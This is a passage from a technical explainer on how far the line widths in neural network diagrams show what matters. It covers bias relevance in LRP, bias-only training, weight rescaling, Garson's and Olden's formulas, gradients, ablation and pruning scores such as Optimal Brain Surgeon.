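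Later descriptions of LRP also include the bias in the total. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) allows biases to receive part of the relevance. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) writes the bias as a weight from a neuron whose activation is 1, and notes that without biases the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

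Hobson solves this by adding constant inputs of 1 to the network, one for each bias, and treating them like any other input. Relevance then flows back to these constants as well as to the pixels. This produces a heat map and a score for each bias, with no relevance lost. A single shared constant would give one combined score for all the biases.

Giving the bias its own share can also prevent very large scores. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and −0.99 to a ReLU neuron with a bias of 5, so it outputs 5.01. If LRP ignores the bias, it divides the output in proportion to two numbers that sum to 0.01, and the inputs get scores of 501 and about −496. If LRP treats the bias as a constant input, the scores are 1, −0.99 and 5. Dividing by the full total can still produce very large scores if the bias and the inputs nearly cancel, and Bach and colleagues add a small stabilising term to the denominator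 for such cases. Hobson avoids this division by tracking the ratio of each node's relevance to its value.

DeepLIFT handles biases differently. It compares the input with a baseline, such as a blank image or the dataset average, and divides only the difference between the two outputs among the inputs. Each neuron's bias is the same in both cases, so it cancels when one neuron total is subtracted from the other. In the ReLU example with a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises from 13.12 to 14.77, and the difference of 1.65 divides into 1.49 for I1 and 0.16 for I2. Hobson offers such a baseline as a second solution.

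The two solutions can disagree when a neuron is saturated. One example is the logistic version of the plotnet network with I1 = 1 and I2 = 0. The logistic function gives 0.5 when its total is zero, and Hobson would count this offset as another bias. If it is counted, the constant-input method attributes −0.027 to I1 through H1 and −0.038 through H2. Comparing with a baseline of (0, 0) gives −0.0000008 and −0.038, as in the earlier table.

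The difference comes from H1. I1 supplies 1.49 of H1's total of 14.61, so the constant-input method gives I1 about a tenth of the credit, even though H1's output would be practically the same without I1. The baseline method accounts for this, but its result depends on the baseline chosen. With a baseline of −9 for I1, the score through H1 would be about −0.30.

### Training only the biases

The four versions of the hand-designed network show that a few edges can serve several functions. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) took this further in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* by freezing networks' random weights and training only the biases of the hidden nodes. They proved that if the hidden layer is wide enough, some choice of biases will almost certainly let such a network approximate any given continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded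 range of inputs.

The proof uses biases to turn nodes off. An ordinary network with suitable weights can approximate any such function, and a sufficiently large random layer will almost certainly contain a group of nodes with weights close to that network's. A very negative bias keeps a ReLU node at zero, so the right biases can turn off every node outside the group.

The proof shows that a solution exists, but its estimate of the required width is useless in practice. To imitate a network with one input, three hidden nodes and one output, it calls for over 8 trillion random nodes. (This is for a 90% chance of matching every weight and bias to within 0.05.)

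In their experiments, much smaller layers were enough. They used one network with 32,000 hidden nodes for seven tasks, each with small grey images to sort into ten classes. One set contained pictures of clothing, another Japanese characters, and the others handwritten digits in several scripts. Only the biases changed between tasks, while the random weights stayed the same. The network did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks, and was significantly worse only on the Japanese characters. It had 32,000 trained numbers per task, compared with about 25 million in the fully trained network.

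A drawing of this network's weights would be identical for all seven tasks, and its line widths would show only the random initial weights. So edges alone don't determine what a network does. Ordinary training changes the weights as well as the biases, so line widths can then reflect what the network has learned.

The comparison favored bias training in one respect, because both networks had the same very large width. When Williams and colleagues matched the number of trained parameters on the clothing images, bias training was slightly worse in large networks and better in very small ones. A bias-trained network needs far more nodes to have the same number of trained parameters.

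They also tested whether biases work as switches. On handwritten digits, they compared bias training with "mask" training, which leaves the weights and biases random and learns only which nodes to turn off. Both networks had 10,000 hidden nodes and the same random weights. Bias training reached 93.4% accuracy, and mask training reached 91.9%.

The masks left an average of 4,527 nodes on. In the bias-trained networks, about 6,226 nodes had outputs that varied appreciably between images, and turning off the rest lowered accuracy by about 1%. The sets of nodes used by the two methods overlapped more than chance would predict, but less than the sets from two runs of mask training. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference may come from the special training schedule for the masks.

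A bias acts as a switch, and it also adds a constant to the node's output while the node is active. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) analyses both effects in networks with one hidden layer. It records which nodes are active for each input. As long as this pattern stays the same for every training example, changing the biases only changes the constants that the active nodes add to the output. Training is then an ordinary linear regression, with the on-or-off states of the nodes as its variables. It changes the output by the same amount for any two inputs that activate the same nodes, even if the inputs are otherwise very different.

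When a bias changes enough to turn a node on or off for some training example, the regression problem changes too. Chaudhari and Moura proved that, over a fixed training time, the number of nodes that switch for a given input grows at most in proportion to the square root of the layer's width. Making the layer four times as wide therefore halves the upper bound on the fraction of nodes that switch. Their simulations, with 256 to 16,384 hidden nodes, showed the same trend.

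Very wide networks might therefore learn mostly by adjusting constants, with little of the switching that Williams and colleagues use in their proof. But this result assumes a particular scaling of the weights, so it may not apply to the networks in the image experiments.

Williams and colleagues also trained the biases of recurrent networks, whose nodes feed their outputs back into the network at the next step. One such network, with 200 hidden nodes, learned to produce a cosine wave while its weights stayed fixed. The network's Jacobian is a table of how strongly a small change in each node affects every other node one step later. Training the biases changed this table, giving it the structure needed for an oscillation.

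As in the plotnet example, an edge's influence depends on its weight times the slope of the receiving node's activation function, and the bias helps set that slope. For a ReLU node, the slope is either 0 or 1, so the biases help determine which nodes' incoming edges have any effect for a given input.

Since the slope of ReLU is never more than 1, a bias can turn off an edge but can't make it stronger than its weight. This probably explains a failure in another experiment, in which the networks had to produce a more complicated oscillation. When the random weights were too small, the bias-trained networks reproduced the first peak and then went flat. Fully trained networks with the same number of trainable parameters could learn the task regardless of the initial size of their weights.

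## Is a thicker edge more important?

A thick edge can matter less than a thin one, as with the saturated node H1. Thickness can also be misleading without saturation, because two networks can have very different weights and still return the same output for every input.

### One function, two drawings

If the total of a ReLU node grows by some positive factor, its output grows by the same factor, and an outgoing weight that shrinks by that factor cancels the change. For a node with incoming weight w_in, bias b and outgoing weight w_out, and for any c above 0,

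(w_out / c) × max(0, c × w_in × x + c × b) = w_out × max(0, w_in × x + b)

Replacing (w_in, b, w_out) with (c w_in, c b, w_out/c) therefore leaves the function unchanged. The two networks below have two inputs, two hidden ReLU nodes and an output bias of zero:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | 4 | 1 |
| Bias of h₁ | −2 | −0.5 |
| h₁ to output | 0.5 | 2 |
| x₂ to h₂ | 1 | 4 |
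| Bias of h₂ | −0.5 | −2 |
| h₂ to output | 3 | 0.75 |

The second network is the first with c = 1/4 at h₁ and c = 4 at h₂. Both compute

2 × max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + 3 × max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

In the first network, plotnet's rule gives the edge from x₁ a width of 7 and the edge from x₂ a width of 2.5. In the second, the widths are reversed. A reader who judges importance by the width of the lines leaving the inputs would pick x₁ in the first drawing and x₂ in the second.

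Some comparisons are still safe. The factor c applies equally to all the edges that enter a node, so the heaviest of them stays the heaviest, and the same is true of the edges that leave it. The product of the weights along a whole path also stays the same, because c cancels. It is 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂ in both networks. But rescaling can change which of two edges is heavier if they are at different nodes.

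This rescaling doesn't work for logistic nodes, since doubling the total doesn't double the output. But the signs of their weights are partly arbitrary. The logistic function of −z is 1 minus the logistic function of z, so one can reverse the sign of every weight at a node, reverse its bias, and adjust the next layer's biases to compensate. For H2 in the plotnet example, the incoming weights would become 0.19 and 0.16, its bias 0.11, its outgoing weight −0.81, and the bias of O1 would rise from 0.56 to 1.37. The network would compute the same output, but every line at H2 would switch between black and grey.

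Weight decay, a common addition to training, removes much of the freedom to rescale. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it favours the network with the smallest sum among those that compute the same function. If the penalty applies equally to both layers and leaves out the biases, the sum for a ReLU node is smallest when its squared incoming weights and its squared outgoing weights have equal totals. The squared weights add up to 26.25 in the first network and about 21.6 in the second. The minimum is 10, reached when both weights on the path from x₁ are √2 (about 1.41) and both on the path from x₂ are √3 (about 1.73). The path with the larger product would then have the thicker lines.

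Even a perfectly balanced network can be hard to read. If a node has 100 equal incoming edges and one outgoing edge, balance makes each incoming weight a tenth of the outgoing one, so inputs that matter a great deal together appear as thin lines. Weight decay also doesn't adjust a line's thickness for how often the node at its end is active.

### Metres and millimetres

Units of measurement cause a similar problem. Suppose a network multiplies a person's height in metres by 2. If someone supplies the height in millimetres instead, the number is 1,000 times larger, so the weight has to be 0.002 to give the same result. The network's answers are the same, but the line is a thousandth as thick if width is proportional to weight.

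Weight decay makes this worse. With a squared penalty, a weight of 2 on height in metres adds 4, while the equivalent weight of 0.002 on height in millimetres adds 0.000004, so training can use the height in millimetres with almost no penalty. An input's units can therefore affect what the network learns as well as how the drawing looks.

The usual remedy is to normalise each input before training by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. A weight then gives the change in a node's total when the input rises by one standard deviation, whatever its original units. *engGNN* (2026), which classifies diseases from molecular data and scores the inputs by their connection weights, normalises its inputs to make the weights comparable.

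But the standard deviation depends on the dataset. If heights have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres among adults and 0.3 metres in a group that includes children, the same weight of 2 per metre becomes 0.2 for the adults and 0.6 for the mixed group. Normalising also shrinks the lines of rare yes-or-no inputs. An input that is "yes" in one case out of 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its line becomes about a tenth as thick, although a "yes" changes the total as much as before. The thin line is reasonable if importance means typical influence across the dataset, but it understates the input's influence for people who answered "yes".

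Normalising also can't separate the effects of inputs that move together. If two inputs always have the same value, weights of 5 and −3 have the same effect as weights of 1 and 1. Weight decay helps because it penalises the first pair more. Neither remedy accounts for the activation function.

### Garson's and Olden's formulas

Because a single edge says so little, researchers have long tried to score each input by combining the weights on all its paths to the output. Two of the best-known formulas are Garson's algorithm, from 1991, and the connection-weight product, usually named after the ecologist Julian Olden. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021), a study that forecasts radon levels in an underground laboratory, sets out both in the same notation. If wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden node j, and vⱼ is the weight from that node to the output, they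 are

Garson: Gᵢ = Σⱼ ( |wᵢⱼ × vⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ × vⱼ| )

Olden: Oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Garson's formula takes the share that Tzeng and Ma used for a single edge, without their adjustment for the data, and sums it over all hidden nodes. As before, vⱼ cancels. The code in NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* also divides by the total, so the scores add up to 1. Olden's formula keeps the signs and sizes of the products, so two paths with opposite signs can cancel each other out.

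Rescaling ReLU nodes doesn't change the result of either Olden's or Garson's formula, because c cancels along each path in Olden's and within each share in Garson's. However, some researchers use a version of Garson's formula whose result does change. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of processing plant material, computes the shares from the incoming weights alone, then multiplies each share by |vⱼ|, so c no longer cancels.

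The two equivalent ReLU networks show the difference:

| | x₁, first network | x₂, first network | x₁, second network | x₂, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olden | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Garson, vⱼ cancels | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Garson, vⱼ kept | 14% | 86% | 73% | 27% |

The version that keeps vⱼ reverses its ranking even though the function is the same. The standard version is stable but loses information, because it counts every hidden node equally, however weakly it connects to the output. All three measures still depend on the units of the inputs.

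### Why the product misjudges the plotnet example

For the plotnet network, Olden's formula gives

I1: 1.49 × (−0.52) + (−0.19) × 0.81 = −0.775 − 0.154 = −0.929

I2: 0.16 × (−0.52) + (−0.16) × 0.81 = −0.083 − 0.130 = −0.213

I1 scores about 4.4 times as high as I2. In the earlier calculation with logistic hidden nodes, raising I1 from 0 to 1 lowered O1's total by 0.038. Raising I2 instead lowers it by 0.032, so the ratio of their effects is only about 1.2.

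The gap comes from H1, which is so saturated that it passes on almost nothing, yet the path through it accounts for over 80% of I1's score. Only the paths through H2 have a noticeable effect, and their products, −0.154 and −0.130, do have a ratio of about 1.2. Garson's formula gives the inputs 72% and 28%, a ratio of 2.6. This is closer to 1.2, but only because the formula happens to give the useless node half of the total importance.

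A correct calculation has to include the slope of the activation function at each hidden node. If zⱼ is the node's total and f′(zⱼ) is the slope there, a small change in input i changes the output node's total at the rate

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × f′(zⱼ) × vⱼ

Olden's formula is the special case in which every slope is 1, so it is exact for a network with linear activations. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that one can read the inputs' contributions directly from such a network's coefficients. With the plotnet weights, the true ratio would be 4.4 if the hidden nodes were linear. It would be 9.3 if they were ReLU nodes, because H1 would be active and H2 would be off. Since the same nine weights allow ratios of 1.2, 4.4 and 9.3, no formula that uses only the weights can be right for all three networks.

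### Comparisons on data with a known answer

An earlier comparison of importance measures used real ecological data, for which nobody knows the true importance of each variable. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) simulated data with relationships they had defined, trained networks on the data, and checked which measures ranked the variables correctly.

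Olden's product did best, with an average similarity of 0.92 between its ranking and the true one, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was the only method that consistently put all the variables in the right order, while the others found only the first few or none. Garson's algorithm came last, although it was the most common method in ecology at the time.

This is good evidence against using Garson's algorithm on data like theirs, but it has limits. Olden had helped to propose the winning method two years earlier. The scores also measure only how well a method ranks the inputs. On the plotnet network, Olden's product would score perfectly for ranking I1 first, even though it exaggerates the ratio between the inputs almost fourfold. Finally, a simulation tests a measure only on the relationships its designers chose, and Olden's product should do better when those are closer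 to straight lines.

Later simulations reached different conclusions. In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) tested their own method, as Olden had done. They randomised the values of one input at a time and measured how much worse the network predicted. On data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships (in collinear data, the inputs are correlated with each other), their method always ranked the inputs in the correct order of importance and did at least as well as Olden's product.

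In *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, Fischer (2015) argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological flaws and ran a new simulation designed to avoid them. Garson's method was preferable to Olden's in every simulated sample.

Olden's and Fischer's results can both be correct, because either formula can fail badly. Suppose a network computes |x₁| with two ReLU nodes, one for positive values and one for negative, and adds 0.1 × max(0, x₂) with a third. All three nodes have an incoming weight of size 1, and their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and 0.1. Olden's score is 1 − 1 = 0 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, which ranks x₁ last even though it dominates the output. Garson's algorithm correctly ranks x₁ first, with two thirds of the importance.

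Now suppose two ReLU nodes have the same weight of 5 from x₁ and the same bias, which is large enough to keep both always active. Their outgoing weights are 1 and −1, so their contributions cancel and x₁ has no effect. Olden's score is correctly zero, while Garson's formula counts both paths in full. The better formula therefore depends on whether paths with opposite signs are active at the same time, which the weights alone don't determine.

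### Training the same network fifty times

A ranking could also be an accident of one training run. De Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, examined this with 858 surveys of bus passengers in Granada, Spain. Their networks predicted passengers' satisfaction from the scores they gave 12 aspects of the service, such as frequency, speed and cleanliness. The researchers trained 50 networks at each size from 1 to 30 hidden nodes and chose six nodes, the size with the lowest average error. The 50 networks of that size differed only in their random starting weights.

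They then ranked the 12 aspects in each network with four methods. One was Olden's product, and another used the slope of the output with respect to each input. The "perturb" method added noise to an input and measured the change in error. The "profile" method moved one input through its range while holding the others fixed.

The rankings varied greatly from one network to the next. With Olden's product, and especially with slopes, almost any aspect could have almost any relative importance between 0% and 100%. The profile and perturb methods were steadier for a few aspects. Frequency always scored above 70% with profile and above 55% with perturb, while cleanliness never scored above 50% with profile or above 20% with perturb. But de Oña and Garrido judged the rankings from single networks too unpredictable with all four methods.

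Some variation in weights is harmless. For example, two networks might have the same hidden nodes in a different order, which affects neither Olden's score nor Garson's. But slopes depend only on the function a network computes, so the variation in slopes means that the 50 networks had learned different functions. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, expect any network that predicts accurately enough to have the same slopes, regardless of how it was trained. That holds if the data closely determine the function. With 858 opinions on 12 aspects that are probably correlated, many functions may fit about equally well but have different slopes.

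When de Oña and Garrido averaged each method's scores over the 50 networks, the four methods produced similar rankings, which also agreed with earlier analyses of the survey by other techniques. With the profile method, frequency came first at 100%, speed second at 78%, and cleanliness last at 3%. Such an average is better evidence about bus passengers than any one network, but a drawing shows the edges of a single network, whose ranking may be quite different.

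Researchers therefore need to look at several runs before drawing general conclusions from a weight diagram. Baan and colleagues checked the patterns in their drawings against five training runs of each type of network. The NeuralNetTools manual page *Variable importance using connection weights* also warns against comparing the sizes of Olden's scores between models, and recommends comparing only inputs within the same model.

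### What else a line's width can show

Instead of the weight, an illustrator can draw a quantity that takes the data or the rest of the network into account. The last two columns of this table give the edges whose widths would stay the same if someone rescaled a hidden ReLU node, or supplied an input in millimetres instead of metres:

| Quantity | What it measures | Same after rescaling | Same in millimetres |
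|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | The number that multiplies the signal | None | All except edges from that input |
| Gradient | Change in the output per small change in the signal on this edge | Edges from inputs | All except edges from that input |
| Contribution | The amount the edge adds to the next node's total | Edges into the output | All |
| Change under ablation | Change in the output when the edge loses its signal | All | All |
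| Weighted information flow | Information at the sending node about a chosen variable, times the size of the weight | None | All except edges from that input |

("None" refers to the edges at the rescaled node. Edges elsewhere don't change.)

The gradient is the slope from the previous formula, taken along one edge at a time. It estimates the effect of a small adjustment. But it describes the network's behavior only near one input, and Koenen and Wright (2023) warn in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that it can fluctuate abruptly. One remedy they describe, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. Pizarroso and colleagues calculate the gradient for every example in a dataset and report its mean, standard deviation and root mean square. These can differ a great deal. For a network that computes |x|, the slope is −1 for half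 of a symmetric dataset and 1 for the other half, so the mean is 0 and the root mean square is 1.

A gradient can also be zero on an edge that the output depends on. Take a network that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the edge would disappear from the drawing, but replacing x with 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient between a reference value and the actual input, then multiplying by the difference between the two. From 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full difference in output. As with DeepLIFT, the result depends on the reference value. Koenen and Wright note that choosing one is difficult and ideally requires knowledge of the subject.

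Contributions are better for explaining how a node reached its total on a particular input, and the attribution graphs of language models use a version of them. They account for how active the sending neuron is, which also affects a weight's importance and which Baan and colleagues acknowledge their drawings omit. Converting an input from metres to millimetres doesn't change its contribution, but converting it from degrees Celsius to kelvins does, because the zero point moves.

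Ablation measures what the output would lose without a signal, so it comes closest to what most people mean by importance. The result depends on what replaces the signal, and the replacement can produce combinations of values that never occur in the data. *Non-linear dimensionality reduction of signaling networks* treats an input as missing and uses separate models to predict it from the others, rather than fixing it at its average. This measures only what the input adds to the rest, so an input that the others can predict well will seem unimportant even if the network relies on it. The profile method has a similar safeguard in *Visualization and Analysis Tools for Neural Networks* (Beck, 2022), where the other inputs can be held at values typical of a real cluster of cases instead of all being set to, say, their minimum.

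### Information flow

The remaining quantity in the table is meant to trace a particular kind of information through a network. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021), Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues used it to find edges that make a network's decisions depend on a protected attribute, such as a person's sex. They call this dependence "bias", which is unrelated to the constant bias that a neuron adds to its inputs.

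Their measure starts with how much a node's activity reveals about the attribute. Two nodes can together hold information that neither holds alone. Suppose one node carries the result of a coin toss, and another carries the same result if the attribute is 0 and the opposite result if it is 1. Each looks random on its own, but together they reveal the attribute exactly. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore calculate how much a node adds to what other nodes in its layer reveal, and take the maximum over all possible sets of those nodes. To get the flow on an edge, they multiply this number by the absolute value of the edge's weight, a step they call "admittedly heuristic".

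The multiplication brings back the rescaling problem. If a node's activity is made four times as large and its outgoing weights a quarter as large to compensate, the information in the node doesn't change, but the measured flow shrinks with the weights. The smallest networks in the study used leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of each negative total and allows the same rescaling.

Information flow is also an unreliable guide to a node's effect, as two counterexamples in the paper show. A node can contain plenty of information about the attribute but have no outgoing connection that uses it. A node without that information can also act as a gate that controls whether another node's information gets through, so removing the gate changes how the output depends on the attribute.

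Venkatesh and colleagues therefore tested the measure on 100 small networks, each with three inputs and three hidden nodes. They trained the networks on artificial data in which the attribute strongly influenced two of the inputs, then removed each edge in turn. Removing edges with a larger flow of information about the attribute tended to reduce the bias more, but straight-line fits explained only a modest part of the variation. The relationship was stronger in networks of the same size that predicted income from US census data. Since the weight is a factor in the flow, these correlations don't establish how much the information measure adds beyond the weight alone.

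The measure was still useful for choosing what to change. In the networks trained on artificial data, the researchers gradually weakened the parts with the most information about the attribute relative to the correct answer. Bias fell by almost 10 percentage points, and accuracy fell by about 2. In a somewhat larger census network, weakening two whole nodes worked better than weakening six separate edges, although both changes affected six edges.

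The link between flow and effect nearly disappeared in the largest network Venkatesh and colleagues tested, which classified handwritten digits and had five hidden layers of six nodes each. A straight line fit the data very poorly, and the correlations were low and not always statistically significant. They suggest that removing any single edge from a network of this size is unlikely to change the output much. Even this network had only 30 hidden nodes, far fewer than most networks that people would want to understand from a drawing.

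## When can an edge be treated as absent?

Testing edges one at a time can't show which ones a drawing may leave out. Venkatesh and colleagues suspected that removing any single edge from their digit classifier would hardly change its output. If so, every edge would pass the test, even though a network with no edges gives the same answer to every input. Some edges can still be removed without any loss, and the formula for one neuron is enough to identify them.

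### Edges that make no difference

Suppose an edge of weight w carries the signal x to a node whose total is z. Deleting the edge changes the total to z − wx. The network's output can stay exactly the same in three situations:

- The weight is zero, so the edge adds nothing, whatever the signal.
- The signal never varies. If x always equals c, the edge adds the same amount, wc, every time, and one can delete the edge and add wc to the node's bias.
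- Nothing downstream responds. The activation function may give the same output for z and z − wx, the node's outgoing weights may all be zero, or its effects on later nodes may cancel.

An edge with zero weight can be treated as absent for every input, and the zero is visible in the weight matrix. The other conditions depend on which inputs the network receives.

Before treating an edge into a saturated node as absent, one has to check that the node stays saturated without it. Suppose a ReLU node has a total of −2, so it outputs 0. Deleting an edge that contributes −1 raises the total to −1, and the output is still 0. But deleting an edge that contributes −3 raises the total to 1 and turns the node on. The slope at the original total is zero in both cases, so the slope alone can't show which edge is safe to delete. A logistic node is never completely flat, so its saturation can justify only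 an approximation.

### Moving an edge's average into the bias

Signals are rarely constant, but some vary very little. Mean ablation replaces the signal xⱼ on an edge by its average over a dataset, written E[xⱼ]. The node's total becomes

(b + wⱼE[xⱼ]) + the contributions of the other edges

This is the total of a node that lacks the edge and has the bias b + wⱼE[xⱼ] instead of b. On any one input, the original total differs from the new one by

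wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

These errors average zero, and their typical size is the absolute weight times the standard deviation of the source's signal. Removing an edge of weight 10 from a source with a standard deviation of 0.01 therefore causes a typical error of 0.1. Removing an edge of weight 0.5 from a source with a standard deviation of 2 causes a typical error of 1, although that edge's line is much thinner. If the source is constant, removing even the thickest edge causes no error.

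Hidden node H1 in the plotnet example is saturated, so its output is nearly constant. One can therefore delete it and its four edges, and lower the output bias from 0.56 to 0.04 to compensate, with almost no effect on the network's output. The deleted edge from the bias node to H1 was the thickest in the drawing. If plotnet redrew the five remaining edges, the two from the inputs to H2 would have widths of 2.2 and 1.9 instead of 1.04 and 1.02.

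Without the correction to the bias, deleting H1 raises the output node's total by 0.52 on every input, while H2 moves that total by no more than 0.07 over the whole input range. This would make H1 seem like the most important node in the network, even though a constant could replace it.

A similar case occurs in the language model whose string-closing circuit appeared in the first section. The circuit includes an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text. One of the signals that determine which positions it copies from seemed to be constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed this signal at a single value for all their training text, the average prediction error rose by 0.000026. Zeroing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. Treating the signal as constant is a reasonable simplification here, but it still increases the error almost a fifth as much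 as removing the head's output does.

### Scores for pruning

Engineers who prune a network usually score each edge or node and remove the lowest-scoring ones first. The simplest score is the size of the weight, which requires no data. But pruning by weight size removes a thin edge that carries large signals before a thick edge from a node whose output is constant.

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky proposed scoring a node by its "relevance", which is how much the network's error rises when the node is removed and the remaining weights are left unchanged. Measuring this takes a pass through the training data for every node, so they estimate it from a slope. They imagine multiplying the node's output by a coefficient α, which is 1 in the normal network and 0 if the node is removed, and calculate how fast the error rises as α starts to fall from 1. They note that the same procedure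 would work for single connections, with one coefficient for each.

Their simplest test shows why such a score can differ from the weights. A network had four inputs, and input A alone was enough to give the right answer. Inputs B and C tended to match A. Averaged over 100 training runs, the weights from A, B, C and D to the single hidden node were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, so a drawing would have shown three clear lines, but only A had more than negligible relevance. With these average weights and inputs of −1 or 1, the other three inputs together contribute at most 2.07, so they can't outweigh A's 3.15.

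Near the end of training, however, the usual squared error is almost flat, so its slope is a poor guide to what a deletion would do. Mozer and Smolensky demonstrated this with a network that had to turn on if A and B were both on (the rule), or if all four inputs were off (the exception). One hidden node handled the rule and another the exception. With the squared error, the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule node and 0.033 for the exception node, which wrongly ranked the exception higher. When they switched to the absolute error for scoring, they got 1.49 for the rule and 0.17 for the exception.

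Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, kept the squared error and used its curvature instead. Their score, the "saliency" of a weight u, is

s = h u² / 2

where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. The formula comes from approximating the error near the trained weights by a Taylor series, which adds up terms for slope, curvature and so on. Le Cun and colleagues drop the slope because it is zero at a minimum, and the terms beyond curvature because they assume these are small. They also drop the cross terms, which describe how the effect of deleting one weight depends on deleting another. Each score therefore holds all other weights fixed, and the predicted cost of several deletions is the sum of their scores.

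For an ordinary edge, h is the average of the squared signal times the curvature of the error at the receiving node, so the score combines the weight, the signal and the downstream response. But the score also holds the bias fixed, so it doesn't account for the fact that a constant signal could be absorbed into the bias.

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which lets the other weights adjust. It uses the whole table of second derivatives, called the Hessian H. The cost of deleting weight q is

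L = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

and the change in all the weights that achieves this cost is

δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, and [H⁻¹]_qq is its diagonal entry for weight q. The data stay fixed, and the formula still assumes the error is nearly quadratic, but the remaining weights can adjust to compensate.

A single node without an activation function is enough to compare the scores. Let it compute 2x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃, with a bias of zero. The first two inputs each average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The third input always equals 1. If the error is half the average squared difference from the original output, the results are:

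| | Edge from x₁ | Edge from x₂ | Edge from x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Error if nothing else changes (Optimal Brain Damage) | 2 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Error if the edge's average moves into the bias | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Error if all weights adjust (Optimal Brain Surgeon) | 0.38 | 0.095 | 0 |

The thickest edge is the most expensive to delete under Optimal Brain Damage and free under Optimal Brain Surgeon. (Strictly, H has no inverse here because x₃ and the bias do the same job, but Hassibi and Stork add a small constant that solves this.)

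When Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the edge from x₂, it also raises the weight on x₁ from 2 to 2.9, since x₁ can largely substitute for x₂. In a drawing of the pruned network, the line from x₁ would be thicker than before pruning, because part of its weight now compensates for the deleted edge.

Hassibi and Stork tested three pruning methods on a network trained to compute "exclusive or". The network has two inputs, two hidden nodes, one output and nine weights, including the biases, and they drew it with line thickness showing the size of each weight. Pruning by size would delete the output's bias, and Optimal Brain Damage would delete an edge from an input to a hidden node. After either deletion, the network couldn't relearn the task, even with more training. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a hidden node's bias and adjusted the other weights, and the network had zero error without retraining.

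The input edge had to stay because if x₂ reached only one hidden node, turning x₂ on would push the output in the same direction whether x₁ was on or off. For "exclusive or", the output must rise in one case and fall in the other. The two simpler methods chose correctly from some other starting weights, so this example shows that they can fail, but not how often.

The neglected cross terms also matter in larger networks. In a digit-reading network with 2,578 adjustable parameters, Le Cun and colleagues found that their predicted error matched the real error until they had removed about 800 parameters. They attribute the mismatch after that point partly to the cross terms and partly to having to remove larger weights.

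### Comparing edges with chance

The ecologists Olden and Jackson described a randomization test in *Ecological Modelling* in 2002. It compares a network's connections with those of networks trained on data that contain no real relationship. Connections no stronger than chance would produce can then be left out of the diagram.

Kingston, Maier and Lambert (2003), in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, describe a variation:

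1. Train a network on the real data. Record the weight product of each path and each input's overall weight, which is Olden's product from the previous section.
2. Shuffle the target values so that they no longer belong to their inputs, train a new network, and calculate the same numbers.
3. Repeat the shuffling and training many times.
4. Count an input as significant if its real value is more extreme than 95% of its shuffled ones.

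They treat hidden nodes in a similar way, using a version of Garson's formula, then prune whatever isn't significant and start again. The inputs, initial layout and training method stay fixed within each round, but every weight can change.

Kingston and colleagues tried this on artificial data with a known answer. Each value in a time series was 0.3 times the previous value, minus 0.6 times the value four steps back, minus 0.5 times the value nine steps back, plus noise. They gave the network the last 15 values as inputs and five hidden nodes. After several rounds, the procedure had kept exactly the three correct inputs and no hidden nodes, which is right for a linear relationship. This worked with both training methods they tried.

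In an early round of pruning, the network still had all 15 inputs and two hidden nodes. Its largest overall weights, about 3.5 each, were for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which have no direct role in the process. The largest weight for a correct input was −1.34. Yet this network's error on the noisy data was slightly lower than the final network's, 0.542 compared with 0.544, and their outputs were nearly identical when plotted. A reader could not have told from the error or the output that the most prominent inputs in the drawing were irrelevant.

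But an edge that fails the test is still part of the network. It may have learned noise, in which case the trained network may depend on it heavily, and deleting it without retraining could do a lot of damage. Irrelevant inputs can also pass the test by chance. With 12 of them and a 5% threshold, the expected number that pass is 0.6 per round.

The test is also hard to apply to single paths because the labels of hidden nodes are arbitrary. The node called A after one training run may have the same function as node B after another, so the shuffled values for "the path through A" may come from paths that are not comparable. Overall weights avoid this problem but, like Olden's product, ignore the slopes of the activation functions. *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2024) replaces the weights with the slopes of the network's output with respect to its inputs.

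### Two edges can hide each other

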